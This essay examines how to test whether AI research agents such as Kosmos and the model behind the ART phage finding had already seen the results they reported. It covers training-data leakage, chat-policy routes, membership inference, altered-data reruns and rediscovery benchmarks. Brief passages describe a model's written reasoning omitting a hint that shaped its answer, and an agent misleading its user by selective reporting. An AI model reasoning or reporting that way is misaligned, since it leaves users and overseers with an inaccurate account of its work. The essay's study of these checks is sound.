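*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) tests an agent system of the same name, sold by Edison Scientific. The system takes a research objective and a data set and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers. The paper reports seven findings, three of which scientists had already made. The evidence that Kosmos had not been exposed to the scientists' results differs among those three.

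One of them concerns mouse brains. Kamal and colleagues had activated neurons that control body temperature, which put mice into a cool, torpor-like state that protected their brains from injury. They then measured small molecules in the brains of 17 mice: six controls, six that had cooled, and five whose neurons were activated but whose bodies were kept warm. Kosmos's task was to find metabolic changes in these measurements that might explain the protection. It reported that the cooled brains had less of the raw materials for nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) and more of the finished nucleotides. It concluded that the cells were probably recycling old material instead of making nucleotides from scratch. Kamal and colleagues had also pointed to recycling.

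Their preprint appeared after the run, so Kosmos could not have learned the result from it, either in training or by searching. The result could still have reached Kosmos through a talk or a hint in the prompt, especially since Kamal is also an author of the Kosmos paper. Mitchener and colleagues emphasise that Kosmos's estimates of the 15 largest changes agreed almost perfectly with the original estimates (*R*² = 0.998). Because both analyses used the same measurements, that agreement shows mainly that Kosmos did the arithmetic correctly, and it is less informative than the shared interpretation.

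A second finding comes from materials science. Kosmos analysed the conditions under which researchers had made perovskite solar cells. It identified humidity during the heating step as the most important factor, with cells failing above about 60 grams of water per cubic metre of air. The researchers' preprint came out after the training cutoff of every model in Kosmos. In the company's announcement, also titled *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) say they made sure the system could not find the preprint or any paper that cited it. Kosmos also reported that the cells' current fell steadily as the amount of solvent vapour rose. It can't have copied this result from the preprint, because the researchers had not reported it. They later confirmed it.

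The evidence is weakest for a finding about how neurons connect. Kosmos received measurements from eight maps of neural wiring in five species and found that the number of connections per neuron follows a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are very large. It also found that the number of synapses rises as a power of the neuron's length. A preprint by Piazza and colleagues had reported both patterns on 27 February 2025. Rodriques and Hinks state in their announcement that this was before the models' training cutoff, but they later describe all three findings as either unpublished at the time of the run or published after the cutoff. Mitchener and colleagues say only that the preprint was "possibly included" in the training data.

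They reply that Kosmos's search agent did not open the preprint during the run, and that a rerun using models with training cutoffs before the preprint found both patterns again. The rerun is good evidence that Kosmos didn't need the preprint, but it doesn't rule out help from older work. György Buzsáki and Kenji Mizuseki argued in 2014 that lognormal distributions are common throughout the brain, and any recent model's training data probably includes discussion of that idea.

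Kosmos's mistakes are also useful evidence, because a system reciting the preprint would probably have matched it more closely. One of Kosmos's statistical tests wrongly rejected the similarity between species, and some of its fitted values were impossible. Its estimates for connections per neuron correlated only moderately with the preprint's (*r* = 0.46).

### Whether the data give the answer away

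Even if Kosmos never saw the earlier results, the data could have pointed it towards them. Scientists choose what to measure based on a hypothesis, and those choices are visible in the data set. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *AI Cracks Superbug Problem In Two Days That Took Scientists Years* (2025) raised this objection to the Co-Scientist test, suggesting that years of test data would carry "the fingerprints of the hypotheses". The objection mostly doesn't apply to that test, because the Imperial team hadn't supplied its unpublished data, although the scientists who chose the background material knew the answer. It applies much more directly to Kosmos, which received the original researchers' data in all three cases.

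A match with unpublished work is stronger evidence when the data allowed more possible answers. In the solar-cell study, Kosmos compared five factors: temperature and humidity at each of two steps, and the amount of solvent vapour. A random guess would have picked the right one a fifth of the time. The failure threshold and the unreported effect of the vapour are therefore better evidence of real analysis than the choice of humidity. For the neurons, Kosmos received a few prepared measurements and was asked to look for universal principles, which suggested that the data contained some.

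The objection is weaker for the mouse brain finding. Kamal and colleagues had used an untargeted method, which measures whatever small molecules it can detect. One could infer from the experiment's design and Kosmos's objective that cooling protected the brain and that metabolism was involved, but not that nucleotides in particular were.

The human scientists also worked from data from studies that they or their colleagues had designed, so the tests compare human and machine analysis on fairly equal terms. Success shows that Kosmos can reach a similar conclusion once somebody has chosen the problem and collected the right measurements, but not that it could have designed the study.

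A tester can measure how much the objective reveals about the finding by shuffling the mice's group labels and running the system again. If the system still reports nucleotide recycling, the idea came from the prompt or the model's training, not from the measurements.

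## Testing whether the agent had been exposed to the result

Shuffling the labels can show that an answer didn't come from the measurements, but it doesn't identify the source. The model may have learned general biology in training, such as the fact that cells recycle nucleotides, or it may have read the same result that the agent later reported.

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders currently can't tell whether a model reasoned its way to an output or copied it. Mossel would count a near-duplicate in the training data as evidence of plagiarism and the lack of one as evidence of reasoning, but the developers of the major commercial models don't let anyone check. Mossel concludes that claims of AI reasoning aren't scientific by Karl Popper's standard, which requires that evidence could in principle refute a claim. Mossel also describes how a truthful agent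 can mislead its user. The agent reports only that its search found no earlier result, and the user then announces the result as new.

The training data are closed, as Mossel says, but Mossel's conclusion is too strong. A near-duplicate in the training data shows exposure, but the model might still have worked out the result without using it. Outsiders can also run some useful tests without seeing the training data, although each test covers only some of the ways a result can reach an agent.

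### How a known result reaches an agent

The agent could most obviously have seen the result in its training text, which can include papers, web pages, exercises that developers pay specialists to write, and text produced by other models. Anthropic describes its life sciences group as "a single team", whose work ranges from training Claude in biology to laboratory experiments. Biologists on such a team might reasonably teach a model that a repeat array beside an enzyme is worth a closer look. Nothing suggests that they taught Claude about ART itself, but a checker would want to know whether the training included similar examples.

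A user may also type an unpublished result into a chat, and the developer may later train on that chat if its rules allow it.

An agent can also be exposed to the result outside training. Many chat systems keep summaries of earlier conversations and add them to new ones, so, as Mossel points out, the transcript of a single chat may be incomplete evidence. Agents working as a team can pass each other hints through shared files and task notes. The run that found ART had 949 sessions, and an agent in any of them could in principle have left a note that an agent in another session read.

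An agent can also find the answer by searching while it works, as Google's Co-Scientist could have done with the 2023 paper on cf-PICIs. Even if an agent never opens a paper, the search tool may show it a few lines of the abstract.

Finally, people who know the answer may give it away in the prompt or the data, and they can do so gradually and without meaning to. If a team runs its agents five times and rewrites the prompt after each disappointing run, the fifth prompt reflects what the team learned from the first four runs. Mossel wants researchers to disclose all their attempts because unreported failures make AI look more useful than it is. This would also show how the prompt had changed.

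### When a conversation can become training text

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), a policy page dated 16 March, covers consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max), including when they are used with the programming tool Claude Code. Anthropic will use a user's chats to improve its models if the user allows it in the privacy settings or explicitly opts in another way, such as by joining its Trusted Tester Program. This permission covers whole conversations, but not "incognito" chats.

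A conversation can also reach Anthropic's training in two ways that don't depend on that setting. If the company's systems flag a chat for safety review, Anthropic may use it to train the models that enforce its usage rules. If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it. A scientist who has refused permission could apparently still make a whole draft available for training by rating one answer. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, which would make a particular person's draft harder to trace, so an investigator would have to search for the draft's content.

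Anthropic's rules exclude "raw content from connectors" such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation. Mestre says that Claude had access to some of his team's files. The exclusion should cover those files, but it is less clear whether it covers a summary of a file that Claude wrote in its reply, since the reply is part of the conversation.

When Anthropic introduced its current setting for ordinary chats in August 2025, it said it would keep them for five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days otherwise. The permission applied to new chats and to old ones that the user reopened, so a doctoral student who started a chat about a thesis in spring 2025 and returned to it in November could have made the earlier messages available for training too. Business products such as Claude for Work have separate rules, and by default Anthropic doesn't train on chats from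 them.

A chat takes months to affect a released model, and it can take years. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training data up to July 2025, about two months before its release at the end of September. But Anthropic said in August 2025 that the models it was then releasing had started development 18 to 24 months earlier, and a company that keeps a chat for five years can use it in several generations of models.

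Taken literally, Anthropic's denial that it had trained Claude on "any user transcripts" is hard to reconcile with its policy of training on chats when users agree. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 also listed data from users who had opted in as a training source. Anthropic may have meant only Mythos 5, the model that found ART, or only chats whose owners had not agreed. Either way, a policy that permits training on a chat doesn't show that the company trained on it.

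Mestre could make it clearer whether his chats reached the training data by saying which plan he used, how he had set the training option and whether he had ever rated a reply. If he had a business account on its default settings and never gave feedback, his chats are very unlikely to have reached the training data. If he had a consumer account that allowed training, any chat before the model's training cutoff could have reached it.

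### Comparing dates

The easiest test is to compare the date of the earliest record of the result with the model's training cutoff. If the record is from after the cutoff, the model wasn't exposed to the result in training. An earlier date doesn't show that it was exposed, because plenty of text from before the cutoff never gets into the training data.

A checker should use the end of the model's training data as the cutoff. Developers sometimes publish the date up to which a model's knowledge is reliable, which can be much earlier. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave January 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data. A checker who used the January date would wrongly rule out exposure to anything published in the six months between. Developers also train models in stages, and later stages can include newer text, so the cutoff should cover every stage.

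Dates are unlikely to settle the ART case. Mestre says his team knew of the repeats by September 2025 at the latest, and the training data of a model in use in 2026 could easily include some text from after that. Comparing dates also can't detect exposure through run-time search, memory or prompts.

### Reading transcripts and search logs

Those routes should leave traces in a complete transcript, which includes the system's standing instructions, any stored memory, the files the agents opened and everything the search tools returned, even abstracts of papers that no agent opened.

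The order of events is often the most useful evidence. If an agent looks for repeats before it has seen any DNA, it already expected to find them. 张 reports that in the ART run, the agent searched the literature only after it had noticed the repeats. The idea can't have come from that search, though it could have come from something the agent read earlier in the run.

Reading all 215.6 million tokens of the run's record would take more than five years of full-time work, at about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. A checker would therefore have to search the transcripts for words such as "repeat", "array" and "jumbo", the names of people in the field and the identifiers of the phage genomes, and then read the text around the earliest matches.

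A transcript is much less informative about what the model remembered from training, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by putting hints about the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but a checker can't assume that an agent which had seen a result in training would mention it.

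### What the evidence in Anthropic's paper shows

Yoon and colleagues claim that Claude recognised the repeats from the DNA itself. They base this on the session transcripts and on "specific Mythos 5 internal signals that respond to repeated DNA".

A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. Researchers can look for combinations of these numbers, called signals or features, that rise when the model reads a particular kind of input. To test whether Claude uses a signal to notice repeats, they can suppress the signal and see whether Claude stops remarking on them.

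A model could quite plausibly detect repeats in this way. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that whatever followed it will follow again. Induction heads also work on random sequences, so a model can detect a repeat that it never saw in training.

The evidence therefore counts against one kind of exposure, in which the model recites a memorised description of ART without using the DNA. It doesn't rule out other kinds. If two copies of the model read the same DNA, and only one had been trained on Mestre's drafts, the same signals would respond to the repeats in both copies, and both could write that they had seen an array. The signals can't distinguish the two copies, because the repeats really are in the DNA.

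Exposure could have influenced the agent before or after it noticed the repeats. An agent trained on the drafts might be more likely to look at the DNA beside this enzyme, as this agent did during a side investigation, and more likely to treat the repeats as important. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes the agent as calling the DNA "spectacular". This apparent surprise is weak evidence that the result was new to the agent, because a model can write like an excited scientist whether or not it has seen the result before.

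The model's internal activity would be a more useful signal. In 2025 Anthropic researchers described features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that become active when the text mentions a person or thing familiar from its training data. A similar test on Mythos 5 could use "jumbotron", the private name that Mestre's team gave to the enzymes. The researchers would put "jumbotron" and invented names such as "colossotron" into sentences about phages and compare how active such features become. Much stronger activity for "jumbotron" would be a reason to look further, but the test would need to control for the word's other meaning, a giant stadium screen.

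### Searching the training data

A developer can search its training text for the result. Mossel considers training text the most important record to make public and notes that no major commercial model has a public, searchable training set. Some open models are exceptions. Mossel names IBM's Granite family, and the research institute Ai2 has a tool, OLMoTrace, that matches the output of its Olmo models with passages in their training text.

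OLMoTrace searches for identical wording, which is fast but easily misses a result that was worded differently. Mossel raises the same difficulty and adds that the earlier version might be in another language. An investigator looking for ART could partly work around this by searching for the identifiers of the relevant phage genomes, for "jumbotron" and for distinctive sentences from Mestre's drafts. A passage connecting the enzyme with the array would be strong evidence of exposure, but an identifier alone would prove little because the genomes are public.

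If the search finds nothing, the calculation is the same as for a literature search. To estimate the search's recall, one could plant a few rephrased descriptions of known findings in a copy of the data and count how many the search finds.

### Membership inference

Without access to the training data, an investigator can try to infer from the model's behaviour whether a text was in it. This is called membership inference. Models learn by predicting the next token, so they tend to predict text from their training better than new text. For a passage of *n* tokens, the usual measure is the average loss:

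loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of log *p*(token | all the tokens before it)

A low loss means that the model predicted the passage well, which can happen even if it was never exposed to the paper. For example, a standard sentence from a methods section has a low loss either way.

The method has a poor record on large language models. Michael Duan and colleagues (2024) tried five versions of it on the Pythia models, whose training text is public, and in most settings the results were barely better than guessing. The models had usually been trained on each text only about once, among a huge number of others, and many texts outside the training data closely resembled texts in it. Some earlier studies had reported better results, but Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr (2024) showed that, on the data sets used in such studies, simple programs that didn't use the language model did better still.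 The training texts were often older than the other texts, so a program could separate them by their dates and vocabulary.

The method would have another flaw in Mestre's case, because he used Claude to help draft his manuscripts. A model will probably predict text well if it wrote some of it, so we would expect a low loss on his drafts even if Anthropic had never trained on them.

Scientists can run a better test if they prepare for it. Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend inserting randomly chosen text. A laboratory could generate 1,000 random codes, pick one at random, put it in all its drafts and keep the rest secret. If the laboratory later suspects a leak, it can ask the developer for the model's loss on all 1,000 codes. If the model never saw the drafts, the chosen code has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The comparison is fair because the chosen code differs from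 the other 999 only by chance.

A negative result would still be weak evidence that the agent had not been exposed to the result. The model may have seen the code too few times for it to leave a measurable trace, or the developer may have filtered out random-looking strings but kept the scientific text. The test also requires the probabilities the model assigns to text that the laboratory supplies, and many commercial services don't provide them.

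### Asking for the result without the data

A simpler test is to ask the model about the subject without giving it DNA sequences, a search tool or memory of earlier chats. For ART, the questions could start broad ("What might lie beside reverse transcriptases in jumbo phages?") and become more specific ("Does this enzyme have a repeat array beside it?"). Specific questions can detect knowledge that the model wouldn't recall from a broad question, but they also make the answer easier to guess.

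To account for guessing, the checker should ask the same questions about similar enzymes that have no array. Suppose the model predicts a repeat array for ART's enzyme in 30 of 100 attempts. If it also predicts one in about 30 of 100 attempts for the other enzymes, it is just guessing that enzymes have arrays. If it predicts one in only 2 of 100 attempts for the others, it probably has some information about ART's enzyme.

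"Jumbotron" would be a good word to ask about, for the same reason that it would be a good test of the internal signals. A correct answer might still be a guess, because biologists could form the name by combining "jumbo phage" with "retron". If the model also mentioned the array, a lucky guess would be a much less likely explanation. The checker would need the exact model from the original run, because newspapers have printed the name since September 2026 and a newer model could have learned it from them.

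A model that fails to produce the result may still have seen it, because models don't always recall a fact when asked about it in the reverse direction. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Similarly, a model that had read "jumbotrons have repeat arrays" might not mention jumbotrons when asked which enzymes have repeat arrays. The checker should ask in both directions and treat a failure to produce the result as mild evidence against exposure.

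### Rerunning with altered data

An investigator can also change the data so that the known answer is wrong. In real ART arrays, the units are about 200 letters long. The investigator could shorten every unit to 140 letters in a private copy of the genome, turn off the agent's search tools and ask it to examine the copy. An agent that reads the sequence should report units of about 140 letters, so one that reports 200 is relying on something it learned elsewhere.

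In a related experiment, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. This mostly lowered models' scores by modest amounts, and the best models lost very little. The large drops came when the researchers added a sentence that looked relevant but wasn't. Mossel cites the experiment but overstates the effect of changing names and numbers, writing that it made models' performance "collapse". The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is more useful as a guide to designing such a test than as evidence of how today's agents behave.

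Changing the length of the units tests whether the agent can describe what it reads, but not why it chose to look there. To test that, the investigator could prepare three sets of genomes: the originals, copies without the array beside ART's enzyme, and copies with the array moved beside an unrelated enzyme. An unexposed agent should find the moved array about as often as the original, if the two enzymes are otherwise equally interesting. If the agent keeps examining the DNA beside ART's enzyme even when nothing unusual is there, and rarely does so for comparable enzymes, it may already have had a reason to look there.

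This takes many runs, because an agent given the same task can behave very differently each time, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with Luebbert's Ebola query. Suppose an unexposed agent would find the array in 30% of runs. There is a 34% chance that three reruns would all miss it, and it takes nine reruns to bring that chance below 5%. Repeating the full 21.5-hour search nine times would be expensive. Starting each rerun from the point where the agent opened the DNA would be far cheaper, but it would skip the choice that the investigator wants to test.

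### Rerunning with an older model

Another option is to repeat the analysis with a model whose training ended before the result existed, as the Kosmos team did for its finding about neurons. If the older model also finds the result, exposure in training wasn't necessary to find it, though the newer model may still have been exposed.

If the older model fails, it may be because it lacked the leaked answer or because it is worse at biology. To separate the two, the investigator can give both models similar problems whose answers neither has seen. If the older model does about as well as the newer one on those but fails on the disputed problem, it becomes more likely that the newer model had been exposed to the answer. Mossel suggests a related statistical comparison between a model's performance on old knowledge and on newly derived knowledge.

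Choosing the older model is difficult for ART. Mestre began studying the enzymes in 2022 and has said only that his team had noticed the repeats by a certain date. A model trained before 2022 would be safe but couldn't do the work. A model from 2025 might be able to, but without Mestre's dated drafts nobody can tell whether its training ended early enough.

Mossel points out that even the original team may be unable to repeat its own experiment, because developers keep updating their models. Developers also retire old models. Open-weight models avoid this problem because users can download an exact copy, keep it and run it themselves.

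### How much a match should count

The tests rarely give a definite answer, but a likelihood ratio can show how far each piece of evidence should move an investigator's opinion. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system was exposed, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system wasn't:

odds of exposure afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose an investigator puts the odds of exposure at 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) before looking at any evidence. The numbers in this example are all illustrative, not estimates for ART.

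| Evidence | Probability if exposed | Probability if not exposed | Ratio | Probability of exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports describe a pattern visible to anyone who reads the DNA | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Internal signals respond to the repeats | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 20% |
| The model can't state the result without the data | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 15% |
| Both reports contain the same peculiar error | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 | 93% |

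The match on the visible pattern barely changes the probability that the agent had been exposed to the result, but this comparison assumes that exposed and unexposed agents would both have looked at that stretch of DNA. If hardly any unexposed agent would have looked there, the agent's choice of location is separate evidence of exposure, with a higher likelihood ratio than the match.

A shared, unusual error is much stronger evidence of exposure than a shared correct result. If a student had counted 17 repeats in an array that has 18, and the agent's report also gave 17, that would suggest the agent had seen the student's result. But the investigator would first have to rule out a common source. If both groups had used a program that always misses the last repeat, they would make the same error without any leak, and the ratio would be close to 1. So far Mestre has described matching genes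 and viruses, but no shared mistake.

The probability of exposure also depends on the starting odds. If the account's settings and the developer's rules made a leak very unlikely, at odds of 1 to 99, the same peculiar error would raise the probability only to 34%, so it makes sense to check the account type before running elaborate tests. An investigator can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Ten matching genes in the same stretch of DNA count as one match, because anyone who found the stretch would list all ten.

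### Who holds the records

Anthropic holds most of the decisive records in the ART case because it both developed the model and ran the agents. When a university laboratory runs a commercial model, the laboratory has the transcripts and the developer has the training data, so neither can answer every question about exposure alone.

| Record | Who has it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Account type, training setting and feedback given | The user and the developer | Whether the rules allowed training on the chats |
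| Dated drafts and chats | The user, and the developer if it has kept copies | What there was to leak, and when |
| Training text and the list of chats used | The developer | Whether the result was in the training data |
| Prompts, transcripts, search logs and earlier attempts | Whoever ran the agents | Whether the result arrived during the run |
| The exact version of the model | The developer, or anyone for open-weight models | Whether the model knows the result without the data |

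Mossel proposes that a discovery attributed to an AI system should count as scientifically valid only if four things are public: the code that trained the model, the full training data in searchable form, the model's architecture and weights, and the complete transcript. The transcript is the easiest to supply, and there is a good case for requiring it. The training code would add little to a check for exposure. Releasing the weights would let outsiders run nearly all the tests themselves, but the company would be giving away its main product.

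When the suspected leak is a private conversation, a neutral examiner could check the training data without making it public. Mestre would give the examiner his drafts and permission to look for them. Anthropic would run the examiner's searches on the training data and put the examiner's questions to the original model, and both sides would see only the conclusions. Publishing the data would expose many other users' chats and, if Mestre's drafts were in it, would reveal his unpublished work to competitors. The examiner would still depend on Anthropic to supply the right data and model, but this would be a much stronger check than a statement to the press.

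Some of these records are also moving from developers to their customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced in September that the company would store business customers' data in cloud systems the customers control. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use its Fable 5 and 5.1 models under "zero data retention", which means Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and responses. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

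If the developer doesn't keep a laboratory's chats, unpublished results are less likely to leak, but the laboratory can't rely on the developer's dated copies as evidence. A laboratory that controls its own storage should therefore regularly submit a digital fingerprint of its chat records to an outside timestamping service. Consumers who have refused to let their chats be used for training should also export important ones promptly, because the developer may not have a copy by the time a dispute begins.

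## Rediscovery used as a test

Researchers also test AI systems by having them rediscover known results. Checking a new biological claim can take months of laboratory work, but a tester who already knows the answer can score the system's answer immediately and repeat the test on many questions and on every new model. The comparisons with unpublished work on cf-PICIs and in the Kosmos study were tests of this kind. Published answers are much easier to collect, but the system may have seen them.

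The approach is older than language models. BACON, the early program that rederived scientific laws, looked for ratios and products of measurements that stayed constant. For the planets, the cube of the average distance from the Sun divided by the square of the orbital period is the same. King argues that BACON mattered because it broke part of discovery down into explicit steps, not because it found the laws again. Its programmers also chose which measurements to supply, and supplying only distances and periods makes the law much easier to find.

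### Swanson's A–B–C method

In biomedicine, the usual test case is Swanson's 1986 link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* (2025) describes it as the most common baseline for literature-based discovery, in which software looks for hypotheses that are implicit in published papers.

Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, not a physician, was interested in what he called "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains that such knowledge is in print but goes unnoticed because its parts belong to different fields, whose researchers are unaware of one another.

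People with Raynaud's have attacks in which the blood flow to their fingers stops, usually in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a software tool for this kind of search, describes Swanson's steps:

1. He began with papers on Raynaud's syndrome (A). A few reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous, or thick, and that their red blood cells were less flexible than normal.
2. He took blood viscosity as a middle term (B) and looked for papers on it whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.
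3. Some of those papers reported that dietary fish oil (C) made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
4. The papers on A and the papers on C did not cite each other, and nobody had proposed the link, so he suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

The directions of the two effects matter. If fish oil had made blood thicker, the same chain would have suggested that it worsens Raynaud's. The chain also provides only a hypothesis, because thick blood might accompany the attacks without causing them. Several separate middle terms make a stronger case than one. When Swanson later linked magnesium deficiency to migraine, he described eleven neglected connections.

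After the hypothesis was proposed, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah gave 32 patients with Raynaud's either fish oil or olive oil and measured how long they could expose their fingers to cold before an attack. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to 47. The benefit appeared in patients whose Raynaud's occurred on its own, but not in those who had it because of another disease. They published the full results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989).

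In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) cited an early report of the trial as support for his method. The trial was small, but it supports the idea that the method can lead to a correct hypothesis. It is weaker evidence for the reasoning behind the hypothesis, because its abstract reports finger blood pressure and the timing of attacks, not blood viscosity.

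### The time-split test

In a time-split test, researchers give a system only material from before a certain date and see whether it reaches results that people found later. To recreate Swanson's case, *Make Literature-Based Discovery Great Again through Reproducible Pipelines* limits a PubMed search to titles from before December 1985, which returns 1,273 records on Raynaud's and 153 on fish oil. *BioDisco* (2025), which describes a team of AI agents that propose biomedical hypotheses, also includes a time-split test and states that existing methods rarely undergo a rigorous one.

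The date limit does little to hide the answer if the system contains a language model trained after that date. Any current model was probably trained on many accounts of Swanson's work, and restricting its search tool to papers from before 1986 doesn't remove what it learned from them. Testers can instead use results that appeared after the model's training cutoff, but that leaves only a short period to draw from, and they need new questions when the next model comes out. They could also train a model only on old text, but it would probably be much weaker than the agents they want to evaluate.

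How testers pose the question can also give away the answer. In a closed search, the tester supplies both A and C, and the program only has to find the terms that connect them. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes a closed search in which the researchers named both Raynaud's and fish oil at the start. In an open search, the program receives only A and has to find C.

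Open searches are much harder. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a program started from Raynaud's and ranked everything indirectly connected to it. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a statistical measure of association. The paper also questions whether matching Swanson is a good test, since that assumes his way of searching was correct. It maintains that he did not use an open search in this case, whereas *EpiphaNet* describes him as working outwards from Raynaud's.

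A third weakness is that testers tend to choose only targets that proved true. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 links from the literature of 1985, and later research confirms 10 of them. A test built from those 10 would give the program a perfect score, even though the other 990 were wrong or untested. To measure false alarms, a tester also needs links that looked plausible at the time but were refuted by later experiments.

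Some hypotheses often used as rediscovery targets may not be true. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* uses three of Swanson's hypotheses as targets, one of which links the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin with Alzheimer's disease. A 2012 Cochrane review of the trials concluded that the benefit of such drugs for people with Alzheimer's was unproven. A program that recovers this link has therefore reproduced Swanson's hypothesis but may not have found a real relationship.

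### Plato-Bio and the fish-oil link

*Plato-Bio* (Creadore, 2026) describes an open-source system for biological research and reports a small time-split test of the part that ranks possible links. The test used no language model, so the answer could not have leaked from a model's training.

Creadore gave the program six PubMed records from before 1986. Three were about nifedipine and one was about prostaglandin E1, both of which doctors had already tried for Raynaud's. The remaining two formed Swanson's bridge. One was a 1976 report of abnormal blood viscosity in Raynaud's, and the other was a 1985 report that fish oil lowered viscosity. An additional record served as a negative control. The program ranked the candidates in four ways.

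| Ranking method | What raises a candidate's rank | Rank of fish oil |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Appearing often in the records | 3rd |
| TF–IDF | Sharing words with the topic, especially rare words | 2nd |
| Bridge | Having separate A–B and B–C records | 1st |
| Evidence-aware score | Bridges, shared words, varied sources and complete citations, with a penalty if the link is already known | 1st |

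Counting mentions is a poor way to look for new treatments because it favours those that people have already written about. The bridge method avoids this problem, but the choice of records almost guaranteed that it would succeed. Creadore had selected the two papers that connect fish oil with Raynaud's and labelled the concepts in each record by hand.

The evidence-aware score made the test even easier to pass. The weights of its positive parts add up to 1, and the penalty for a known link is also 1. If each part runs from 0 to 1, neither nifedipine nor prostaglandin E1, whose links were already known, could score above zero, so fish oil only had to beat the negative control. The date-limited PubMed search described above returned 1,426 records, and a program using all of them would have had to rank fish oil against far more candidates.

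One hand-picked task can show that the program carries out the A–B–C steps as intended, but not how often those steps lead to a correct answer. Even if Creadore had drawn the task at random, a method that works on only one task in five would have had a 20% chance of passing.

Creadore acknowledges most of these limits, including that records outside the chosen set could change the ranking or reveal an earlier report of the link. The paper calls for many historical tasks, chosen by several experts and registered in advance, with harder decoys and blinded evaluation.

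### FIRE-Bench and the training cutoff

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, tested whether agents could rediscover findings by running their own experiments. For each of 30 papers on the behaviour of language models, they gave agents a research question, the data sets and the measures to use, but withheld the experimental design and the conclusion. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in a long text. The published answer is a U-shape, with the best accuracy when the information is near the start or the end.

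A language model split each agent's conclusion into single claims and compared them with the paper's claims. Wrong claims and missed claims both lower the F1 score, which is out of 100 here. The best agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7, and the other three scored between 31.9 and 41.9. Ten other tasks, on computer vision and neural networks, were harder for the three agents that attempted them.

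None of the 40 tasks is biological. The closest concerns whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for patients of some races, and the agents made a mistake on it that would also matter in biology. The original researchers had removed every indication of race from the patients' notes, put back a single racial label, and compared the predictions. The agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race, so they could not isolate the label's effect, and two of the four scored zero.

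Most of the experiments date from August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. Such tests can become outdated quickly. Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether agents can reproduce published results from the original code and data. It was hard for earlier agents, but its maintainers declared it solved after Claude Opus 4.5 did well.

FIRE-Bench uses a more lasting check for exposure. Wang and colleagues compared agents' scores on papers from before and after each model's training cutoff. Because newer papers might also be harder, the team rated each task's difficulty without using the agents' scores, and compared only tasks of similar difficulty. The table gives the OpenHands agent's average F1 scores with two models, and the number of tasks in brackets.

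| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after cutoff | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

If the agents had mostly been repeating what they remembered, they should have done consistently better on the older papers, but they did better in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. Wang and colleagues conclude there was no strong sign of contamination, but they don't claim to have ruled it out. The cutoff dates are approximate, nobody outside the companies knows what was in the training data, and the groups are small.

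The small groups are a serious limitation. On medium tasks, GPT-5 scored 21 points higher on the older papers. Based on the reported spread of scores, a rough 95% interval for that difference is −5 to 47 points, so the data are consistent with no leakage or a lot of it.

Wang and colleagues also argue that an agent can't succeed from memory alone, because it still has to write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. These steps make recall less of a problem, but an agent that remembers the U-shape still knows which experiment to try and which result to trust.

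This scoring also counts a true claim as an error if it isn't in the original paper, which is a drawback for anyone interested in new findings. Wang and colleagues checked how often this might have happened and found that between 4.5% and 10.9% of unmatched claims, depending on the agent, were plausible alternatives. Most of the rest contradicted the paper or didn't address the question. The problem could grow as agents improve and make more true claims that the original researchers missed.

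### TruthInsightBench and the fixed literature date

In *TruthInsightBench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by scoring the evidence for a claim instead of its match with a known answer. They built 40 tasks from studies published between 2018 and 2024. They gave each agent a neutral research goal and the study's data, but not the study's conclusions or method of analysis. Five tasks are in life science, four are in neuroscience, and the rest are in fields such as physics and energy.

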